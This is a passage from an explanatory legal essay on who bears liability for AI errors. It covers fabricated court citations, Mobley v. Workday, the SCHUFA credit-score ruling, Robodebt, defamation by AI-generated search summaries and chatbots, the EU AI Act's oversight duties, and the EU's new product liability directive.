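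Those figures leave out invented citations that no judge noticed, and judges checking more often may explain part of the growth. Canadian data show a similar rise, however. Law360 Canada found seven decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, sampled 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the great majority of those lawyers worked alone or in small firms. They have fewer colleagues who might catch a mistake before it reaches a judge.

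Penalties vary widely. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that a federal court in Oregon imposed more than $100,000 on one lawyer. American Legal Blogger puts the total of such penalties in American courts in the first quarter of 2026 at just over $145,000, so sums that large must be rare. Courts also impose other sanctions. One court suspected AI use and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (July 2026). A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

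A lawyer can breach the duty to check a filing without being penalized for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer on the case, accepted responsibility for the errors even though he had received the brief at the last minute, and his lack of time reduced the consequences for him.

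Lawyers remain responsible for checking a chatbot's citations because judges and opponents rely on the filings lawyers sign. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A lawyer who copied a citation from a trainee's memo would also have to check it. Asking the chatbot whether its citation is real is a weak check, since whatever caused it to invent the case may also cause it to say the case is real.

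These sanctions protect the court and the opposing side. A client may also have a negligence claim against the lawyer, but would have to prove that the false citation caused them to lose the case.

### Whether full checking defeats the purpose

Lawyers can usually check an AI tool's citations and still save time, because checking that a case exists is much quicker than finding a useful one. This mostly answers professionals' objection that a tool saves nothing if they have to redo all its work. If a brief has 20 citations and each has a 1% chance of being invented, there is an 18% chance that at least one is invented. Looking them all up at three minutes each takes an hour and catches almost every invented case. Confirming that a real case supports the argument takes longer, but a careful lawyer had to read the important cases before AI as well.

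The objection is stronger for programs that read scans. A radiologist can check a flag quickly by inspecting the marked area, but must read the whole scan to confirm that one without flags is clear. If the standard of care required a full reading every time, the program could still catch what the radiologist overlooked, but it would not save any reading time.

A large trial suggests that hospitals can safely do less checking in at least one setting. Sánchez reviews the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial tested one AI system in one country and did not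 measure deaths, but it is good evidence that reducing human reading is not always careless.

How closely a professional checks an AI tool's output should depend on the stakes and on the tool's known error rate. Hand made the same point about the absent barge attendant when he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The attendant had to be aboard when the harbour was busy but could go ashore at other times.

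Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through the program and, as before, a second look costs $5 and catches 60% of misses. The chance of a $50,000 loss is 1 in 500 for each of the 100 scans of a kind the program handles badly, and 1 in 10,000 for each of the other 900.

| Scans given a second look | Cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $5,000 | $8,700 |
| Only the 100 riskier ones | $500 | $6,000 |

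Extending the second look to the other 900 scans would cost $4,500 and prevent only $2,700 of loss, so the hospital does not have to do it under the formula. The hospital keeps most of the time the program saves and spends the rest on second looks at the scans where they prevent the most loss.

This works only if somebody has measured the error rate, including for the kinds of scan on which the program does worst. A professional who doesn't know how often a tool fails cannot show that a light check was enough. The American Bar Association took a similar approach in a 2024 ethics opinion, which bases how much a lawyer must check on the tool and the task. In practice, courts have required lawyers to check every citation, and applying the formula leads to the same requirement because the check takes so little effort and works so well.

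A professional also needs to be able to show later what they did. NHS Resolution advises staff to record how they considered an AI tool's output and why they followed or overrode it. Sánchez endorses a stricter standard, that doctors should be able to justify their decision by something other than the system's recommendation. A radiologist who rejects a flag could meet that standard by noting what they saw in the marked area. For an unflagged scan they did not read, the only available justification is the measured error rate, and the hospital will usually have made the decision to rely on it. Some makers of tools that diagnose without a doctor accept liability themselves, as a later section describes.

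Lighter checking may also make the remaining checks worse. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that adopted an AI tool for colonoscopy. In procedures performed without AI, the doctors' rate of finding growths that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% in the three months before adoption to 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months might explain some of the drop, and one short study cannot show whether it lasts. But a hospital that set its level of checking when its radiologists caught 60% of the program's misses has reason to measure that figure again after a year.

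## Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people

Doctors and lawyers usually see an AI tool's output before anyone acts on it, but a hiring filter may reject a job applicant before any human has read the application, and the applicant has little chance of finding out. Legal responsibility then falls first on the organisation that used the filter. An organisation may delegate a task to a machine, as it may to an employee or a contractor, but it keeps the legal duties it already owed to the people affected. An employer still must not discriminate, a lender must handle personal data lawfully, and a government agency needs a legal basis for demanding money.

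*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) gives an economic reason for this principle. If companies weren't liable for their AI systems' mistakes, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors even where the humans did better work. The tribunal in *Moffatt* applied the principle to an airline's chatbot, and Connecticut has put a version of it into statute. Employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

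The principle leaves open whether the firm that supplied the system has any of the same duties. An American judge has faced that question in a case about a hiring filter, and the EU's highest court in one about a credit score.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software made by Workday, and that he got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

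His main claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately and the needs of the job do not justify it. These claims do not require proof that anyone intended the result. If a filter passes 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants, the second rate is 60% of the first. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

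The federal statutes Mobley relies on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is a software vendor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not explained why the statutes covered Workday. He tried again, arguing that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer.

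In July 2024, Lin accepted the argument that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), relies on the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of one. A firm becomes an agent in this sense when an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated this work to Workday. Lin saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

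Most software vendors would not be agents under this test. If an employer sorts its applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin rejected the employment-agency theory because Workday did not find candidates for employers, and she did not need to decide the third theory.

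Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that if the statutes didn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable. Fraser and Suzor worry about this split between knowledge and control. The agent theory addresses it because the vendor, which knows what the tool does, can be held liable.

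Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage anyone, and knowing that a practice has that effect is not enough to prove intent.

The agent theory lets claimants sue the vendor, but employers can still be liable too. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warns that the federal employment regulator expects employers to answer for their vendors' mistakes. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that an agent is liable for its own conduct under that law, so the claimants do not first have to prove that Workday's customers broke it. A later section describes Colorado's legislation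 on how fault should be shared in such cases.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination statute protects employees but not applicants. Workday asked to appeal that point immediately, and she refused in July.

On 1 June 2026, a judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The data might have been the best evidence of whether Workday's tools discriminate and of what the company knew. The claimants will have to build a statistical case from other material.

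On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse the claimants' request to represent a much larger class. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, that each customer chooses whether to switch those features on, and that recruiters make the decisions. Workday also argues that the claimants' expert had no data on applicants' ages and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

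Workday says the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features didn't disadvantage older applicants, because most applications fail at every employer. Suppose employers without the feature hire 3% of all applicants, while those with it hire 4% of younger applicants and 2% of older ones. Nearly every older applicant would report rejection from both kinds of employer, even though the feature made them half as likely to be hired as younger applicants. Workday's argument does work against individual claims over rejections by employers that never turned the feature on, because the feature cannot have caused those rejections.

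The best-known number in the case comes from Sellers, which reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools in the relevant period. That number measures use of the platform and does not show how many applications the AI features scored.

Private claims matter more now because the federal government has largely withdrawn from enforcement. The employment regulator supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue.

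### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

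The dispute was over Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If SCHUFA was right that it made no decision, the article did not apply to it.

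On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score, would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

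Under this ruling, the scorer's duties depend on how its customers use the score, so it has to ask them to know its legal position. Suppose one bank refuses everyone who scores below 90, while another treats the score as one of ten factors and often lends to people with low scores. A SCHUFA score is a decision when it goes to the first bank, but probably not when the same score goes to the second. The score sent to the first bank is still a decision if an employee approves each refusal but always follows the score.

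The judgment does not define "strongly". Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share would be one way to quantify it. At the first bank, the score is enough to predict the result, so the loan officers' share is close to 0, though the bank could raise it by overruling scores at random.

The lender is still responsible for choosing the scorer and the cut-off, and it still owes the applicant whatever consumer and equality law require of lenders. SCHUFA and Workday both had trouble arguing that the decision was the customer's, because each supplied something close to the decision itself. The American test depends on which function the customer handed over, and the European test on how much weight the customer gave the result. A recruiter who reads every application but almost always follows the filter's ranking might fall outside the American test but within the European one.

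Article 22 mostly gives people the right to have a human look at their case, to put their own side and to contest the outcome. It did not win OQ a loan. In case C-203/22, a phone company had refused a person in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The same court held in February 2025 that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If a scorer claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to see the material and weigh the two interests. These rights let a person legally enforce answerability, which is otherwise a moral demand.

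### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated method to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The public called the scheme Robodebt.

People on unemployment and student benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, and the law based each payment on their income in that fortnight. The scheme instead divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If this average was higher than what the person had reported, and they could not disprove it, the department demanded repayment.

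Averaging is accurate for people whose income never changes, but many people on benefits have incomes that vary a lot. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. She would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. To clear herself, she might need payslips from several years earlier, some from employers that no longer exist.

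Staff had sometimes used averages before, but they had looked into each case. Removing most of that work let the department increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak. The government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid. The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, added A$112 million to settle a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

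A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal to Cabinet omitted this problem.

Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, knew that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew that her minister, Scott Morrison, wanted it. Holmes also found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, because he had been told that new legislation was needed and did not ask why that advice had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding.

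Consequences for individuals came slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It named Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, but could not punish them because both had left the public service. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

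Robodebt was not AI. It was not trained and made no inferences, because its central step was a division by 26. It would probably fall outside both California's definition of AI and the EU's, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A law that protects people only from AI decisions would therefore not have protected Robodebt's victims, whereas the duty to act within the law applied to the scheme regardless of the technology.

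Because the method was so simple, the officials also lacked the excuses that Matthias thought learning machines would create. Anyone with a calculator could have predicted which people it would wrong, and the officials had been told it was unlawful. They met the control condition and the knowledge condition, yet it took more than four years to stop the scheme and several more to establish who had known what. Secrecy, the number of people involved and an unwillingness to hear bad news caused these delays. If a government replaced the division with a model that learned to predict overpayments, outsiders would find its errors harder to detect, but the officials would be responsible for checking its legality on the same grounds.

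### Google's search summaries

An organisation can also harm people by publishing false statements that its AI system generated about them. Google's AI Overviews are short texts that appear above the links on a search results page. The underlying model is general-purpose, but Google uses it here for one task. Google is both the developer and the deployer.

In January 2026, people who searched for a German publisher's name together with the German word for a scam received an Overview whose opening supported the suggestion of a scam. One version described the company as "known for dubious business practices" and linked it to firms that trick people into subscriptions. The publisher had no connection with those firms. The first source cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

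On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted the publisher and a related company an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the statements. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Some accounts date the ruling to June, when it became widely known.

German courts had long treated a search engine as an indirect participant in other people's wrongs, liable only if it failed to act after somebody reported an obvious violation. But the Munich judges held that an Overview is Google's own statement, for reasons set out in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. An Overview has its own wording and structure, and this one contained claims that appeared in none of its sources. The publisher would also have had no adequate remedy if Google had only a search engine's duties, because the websites it might otherwise sue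 had never made the claims.

Google argued that users know AI output can be wrong and can check the links. The judges answered that the text made complete sense on its own and carried no warning, so readers had no reason to check. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify its output. Google also relied on an older ruling that search engines cannot be expected to review everything they display, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The judges thought this applied to links but not to summaries, since Google could compare a summary with the summary's sources. The texts had since disappeared, but this did not help Google because nobody could rule out their return.

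Google won on two statements. One, about working with a debt collector, was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the other did not appear in either text. The judges left open whether Google must check its summaries before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained to Google on 2 February and a similar text still appeared on 10 February.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in mid-June that Google was set to appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that firms must answer for what their systems write, and lists three other rulings. In one of these, a Frankfurt court accepted the idea in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. A court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal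 Court of Justice, which could settle the matter nationally. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich case, judges refused an injunction to a perfume company that complained under trade mark and competition law about AI-generated content on imitations of its scents.

Schneier calculates that if Google's AI Overviews are wrong 10% of the time and people make 5 trillion searches a year, Google produces 16,000 false summaries every second. That figure is right only if every search produces an Overview, and most errors defame nobody. But even if only a small fraction of the false summaries were defamatory, there would be many potential claimants.

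### Walters v. OpenAI

An American court reached the opposite result a year earlier. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but then generated a summary anyway. The summary stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The real lawsuit did not involve Walters. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

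Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and what he already knew about the lawsuit. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since it had worked to reduce such errors and told users about them. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and he could not. Finally, he had suffered no loss.

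The facts and the remedies explain most of the difference between the two cases, more than any disagreement about whether an AI system's words belong to the firm behind it. Only one person read ChatGPT's output about Walters, and that reader had been shown a warning and did not believe the output. The Overviews carried no warning and were available to anyone who searched for the publisher. Walters wanted damages, for which American defamation law requires fault, while the publisher wanted an order to stop, which a German court can grant even against a party that was not at fault.

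The cases conflict over warnings. Cason gave considerable weight to OpenAI's general disclaimers, while the Munich judges held that a chance to check a statement does not excuse the speaker. A general disclaimer may be a fair answer to a user who chose to rely on a chatbot, but it is a poor answer to the person defamed, who never saw it and agreed to nothing. If a warning were always enough, a firm could avoid responsibility to strangers by adding one line of text.

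### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The rulings so far all followed complaints of harm. The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems that apply before any harm occurs. These systems include most AI used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits, as well as many medical devices.

Article 14 applies mainly to developers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires developers to help users stay aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm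 a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring filter must:

- follow the developer's instructions;
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
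- monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it appears to create a serious risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the system, and tell workers before using such a system on them.

Neither article applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

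The two articles meet Green's criticism of oversight policies better than a rule that a human must be "in the loop", because they require competence and authority, which many such rules omit. But Green wanted evidence, before a system goes into use, that the staff can catch its errors, and Article 26 does not require a deployer to produce any. It does not mention time either, unless "support" includes it, so an employer might comply while giving its recruiter 48 seconds for each application. Qazi's trial with trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. To make oversight effective, an employer would have to do more than the text spells out, for instance by testing its recruiters with planted applications, as a hospital can test radiologists with planted scans.

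### Why a breach does not by itself compensate the victim

A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine goes to the state, and the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, although anyone can complain to a regulator. The Munich judges made this point when they held that the publisher could not base its claim on the Act, though they used the Act's definition of a provider to describe Google's role.

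To obtain damages, a victim needs a claim under another law, and a breach may establish only part of that claim. Suppose an employer breaks Article 26 by giving its recruiter no training. The filter ranks a well-qualified applicant 400th out of 500, and the recruiter reads only the top 50. If a trained recruiter would have read the same 50, the lack of training made no difference to the applicant and fails the but-for test. The employer may still be liable for discrimination if the ranking reflects her age or sex, but that claim does not depend on the breach.

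The victim must also show that the duty existed for their benefit. German law allows a person to sue over the breach of a statute meant to protect people like them, but lawyers disagree about whether these articles qualify. The duty to keep logs looks more like a duty to the regulator, while the duty to tell applicants about the filter looks more like a duty to the applicants.

A breach can still be useful evidence. In a negligence claim, a court may treat the statute as a guide to what a careful employer does. If the employer deleted logs it should have kept, a judge may be more willing to believe the applicant's account of what the filter did.

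Legislators can give people a right to compensation when a duty is breached. Article 82 of the GDPR does this for anyone who suffers damage from a breach of that regulation, so a person in OQ's position may have a claim that the AI Act would not provide. But the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that the claimant must prove damage, not just a breach. Conversely, a deployer can follow every instruction, train its staff, keep its logs and still be liable because its filter rejected people unlawfully.

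## Developers' liability for defective systems

A developer that took all reasonable care can still be liable for an unsafe program, because product liability depends on the state of the product, not the developer's conduct. Suppose two firms sell stroke programs with the same weakness. One tested its program thoroughly but missed the weakness, and the other barely tested. Only the second was negligent, but if the weakness makes the programs defective, both firms will normally have to compensate the patients it harms. Those patients must show that the program was defective and that the defect injured them, but they don't need evidence of what the engineers knew or which tests they skipped.

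The EU has rewritten its version of this rule to account for software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that businesses first sell or put to use after 8 December 2026. A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030. A correction in May 2026 fixed the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products first sold on that day under neither directive.

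### What the directive covers

Software is a product under the directive. According to a recital reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, it doesn't matter how a firm supplies the software, so the stroke program would count whether it was built into the scanner or ran in the cloud. In England, the patient's claim could depend on which of these it was. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed and supplied outside any commercial activity. But *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that a firm that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

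Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. If a hiring filter wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant's lost wages do not count unless they result from one of these kinds of damage. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data-protection law instead.

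### When a system is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use, connected products, any recall and the needs of the intended users.

Courts applying Article 7 must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects it. If a lift controller learned to cut waiting times by closing the doors sooner, and the doors then crushed a passenger's hand, the maker could not escape liability by pointing out that the controller had learned this on its own. Matthias thought that unpredictable learning might leave nobody responsible, but Article 7 does not require a court to find that anyone predicted the lift's behaviour.

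Statistical errors are harder to classify. If a developer discloses that its stroke-detection program misses 3% of strokes, a patient whose stroke it misses cannot easily argue that people were entitled to expect perfection. The patient's lawyer could argue instead that the program exists to prevent harm, and that Article 7 requires courts to consider "any failure" of such a product to fulfil its purpose. If courts always accepted that argument, every missed stroke would prove a defect.

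A better approach is to judge the program by its record on scans of the relevant kind. A program that misses 3% of strokes everywhere in the brain may be safe enough, but one with the same overall rate is defective if it misses every stroke at the back of the brain and the instructions don't warn of this. The judgment also depends on what the program is compared with. If radiologists working alone miss 6% of strokes and the newest rival program misses 1%, a program that misses 3% is better than the radiologists but worse than the rival. Under the directive, a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, but this only partly settles which comparison to use.

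### Who is liable, and for how long

Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, and its definition of "manufacturer" includes a firm that puts its own brand on somebody else's product. If a supplier's lane-keeping software makes a car defective, both the supplier and the carmaker are liable. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that they can be liable even if they had no contract with the injured person.

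If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, a fulfilment service provider is liable, which is a business that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Distributors and some online platforms become liable if no responsible firm in the EU can be identified and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of a request. A program bought online directly from a developer outside the EU may involve none of these businesses, so a patient injured by it may have only the developer to sue.

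Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under Article 11, they lose this defence if the defect results from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause is within their control. Control here is much broader than the day-to-day control discussed earlier. A developer has control if it supplies or authorises changes to the product, or even if it just can send updates.

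Suppose the stroke program works well in 2027, but an update in 2029 makes it miss small bleeds. The developer cannot defend itself by proving that the original version was safe. It may also be liable if it learns of a dangerous fault that an update would fix and doesn't send one. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to provide security updates. One of its recitals, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, confirms that failing to provide them could trigger product liability. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product first went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

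A deployer can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product-safety rules define a substantial modification, courts use that definition. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

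A hospital does not become the stroke program's manufacturer by adjusting the threshold within the range the instructions allow. A hospital that retrains the program on its own to read children's scans probably does, and would then be liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It could still avoid liability for a defect in a part the retraining did not affect. If the developer had agreed to the retraining, the change would be within the developer's control and the developer would remain liable. Ordinary maintenance should not make a hospital the manufacturer. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, wanted the German law to make clear that people who install, maintain or repair products do not normally become manufacturers.

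### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For a patient with no access to the program's test results, this could be nearly as hard as proving negligence, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is, for example, a million lines of test output. In the Workday case, lawyer-client privilege kept bias-testing data from the claimants. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many EU countries do not extend this privilege to communications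 with in-house lawyers.

Article 10 adds presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
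| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

A developer's breach of the AI Act could help an injured patient, even though the Act gives no right to compensation. Michot and Kristensen count the Act among the laws whose breach leads to a presumption of defect. But this will be of little use to patients until the Act's postponed duties for medical devices begin.

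The last presumption in the table may matter most for opaque systems. It requires the claimant to show that a defect is "likely", a term the directive does not define, and its value will probably differ between countries. Irish claimants already win by showing that something is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a fact is true, so the presumption lowers the standard considerably in Germany.

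### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. The defence depends on what knowledge was generally available, so a small developer cannot use it just because it had not read the research.

The defence will seldom help a developer when a scan-reading program makes an ordinary error. Even if nobody predicted that a metal hair clip would cause an error, the developer could have discovered this by testing the program on scans of people wearing hair clips.

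A better candidate for the defence would be a scan reader sold in 2012 that failed because someone had made tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Researchers first described this weakness of deep neural networks in 2013. Under the new directive, however, courts must also consider what became discoverable while the product was within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that could still send updates after the weakness was published would find it hard to rely on what was known in 2012.

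The defence brings back part of the foreseeability test. A developer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect pays nothing, and the injured person bears the loss unless somebody else is liable. The directive therefore imposes strict liability except where this defence applies.

### A bystander, a defective system and an inattentive driver

Suppose a carmaker sells a car in Germany in March 2027. On a wet evening the lane-keeping system mistakes a line of repaired tarmac for a lane marking and steers the car off the road. The driver has been reading a message for six seconds and does not correct the steering. The car hits a woman waiting for a bus, and she suffers losses of €200,000.

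The woman never bought the car or agreed to its terms, but the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product. She gives the court the police report and a witness's account of the car drifting off the road, and asks for the car's data. If the carmaker disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes a defect. If it complies, the data show that the software followed the repaired tarmac. Running off the road is typical of such a defect, so the court also presumes causation. The carmaker could rebut that presumption by showing that the driver had turned the wheel himself. The accelerator data in Katy complicate the case against Tesla in a similar way.

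The woman can recover the whole €200,000 from the carmaker even if an attentive driver would have steered back in time. The carmaker will probably make this argument instead, and it may well be right about the driver. But under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act or omission both cause the damage, and the driver is a third party as between the woman and the carmaker. The same rule applies if a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the product defective, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Product liability cybersecurity vulnerability as defectiveness of a product* (2024).

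If national law assigned the driver 60% of the responsibility, the carmaker could afterwards seek €120,000 from the driver or the driver's insurer. If it could not collect, the carmaker, not the woman, would bear the loss.

The pedestrian's own conduct could reduce her award. If she had walked into the road while looking at her phone and a court found her 20% responsible, it could cut the award from €200,000 to €160,000. The driver's inattention could likewise reduce any compensation for the driver's own injuries. A clause in the sales contract making the driver responsible for everything would not affect either claim, because Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A warning in the manual could matter, however, because it affects how much safety people could expect.

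In *Benavides*, Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation. Under Article 13 of the directive, it would have owed the claimants all of the compensation if a court had found the car defective, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

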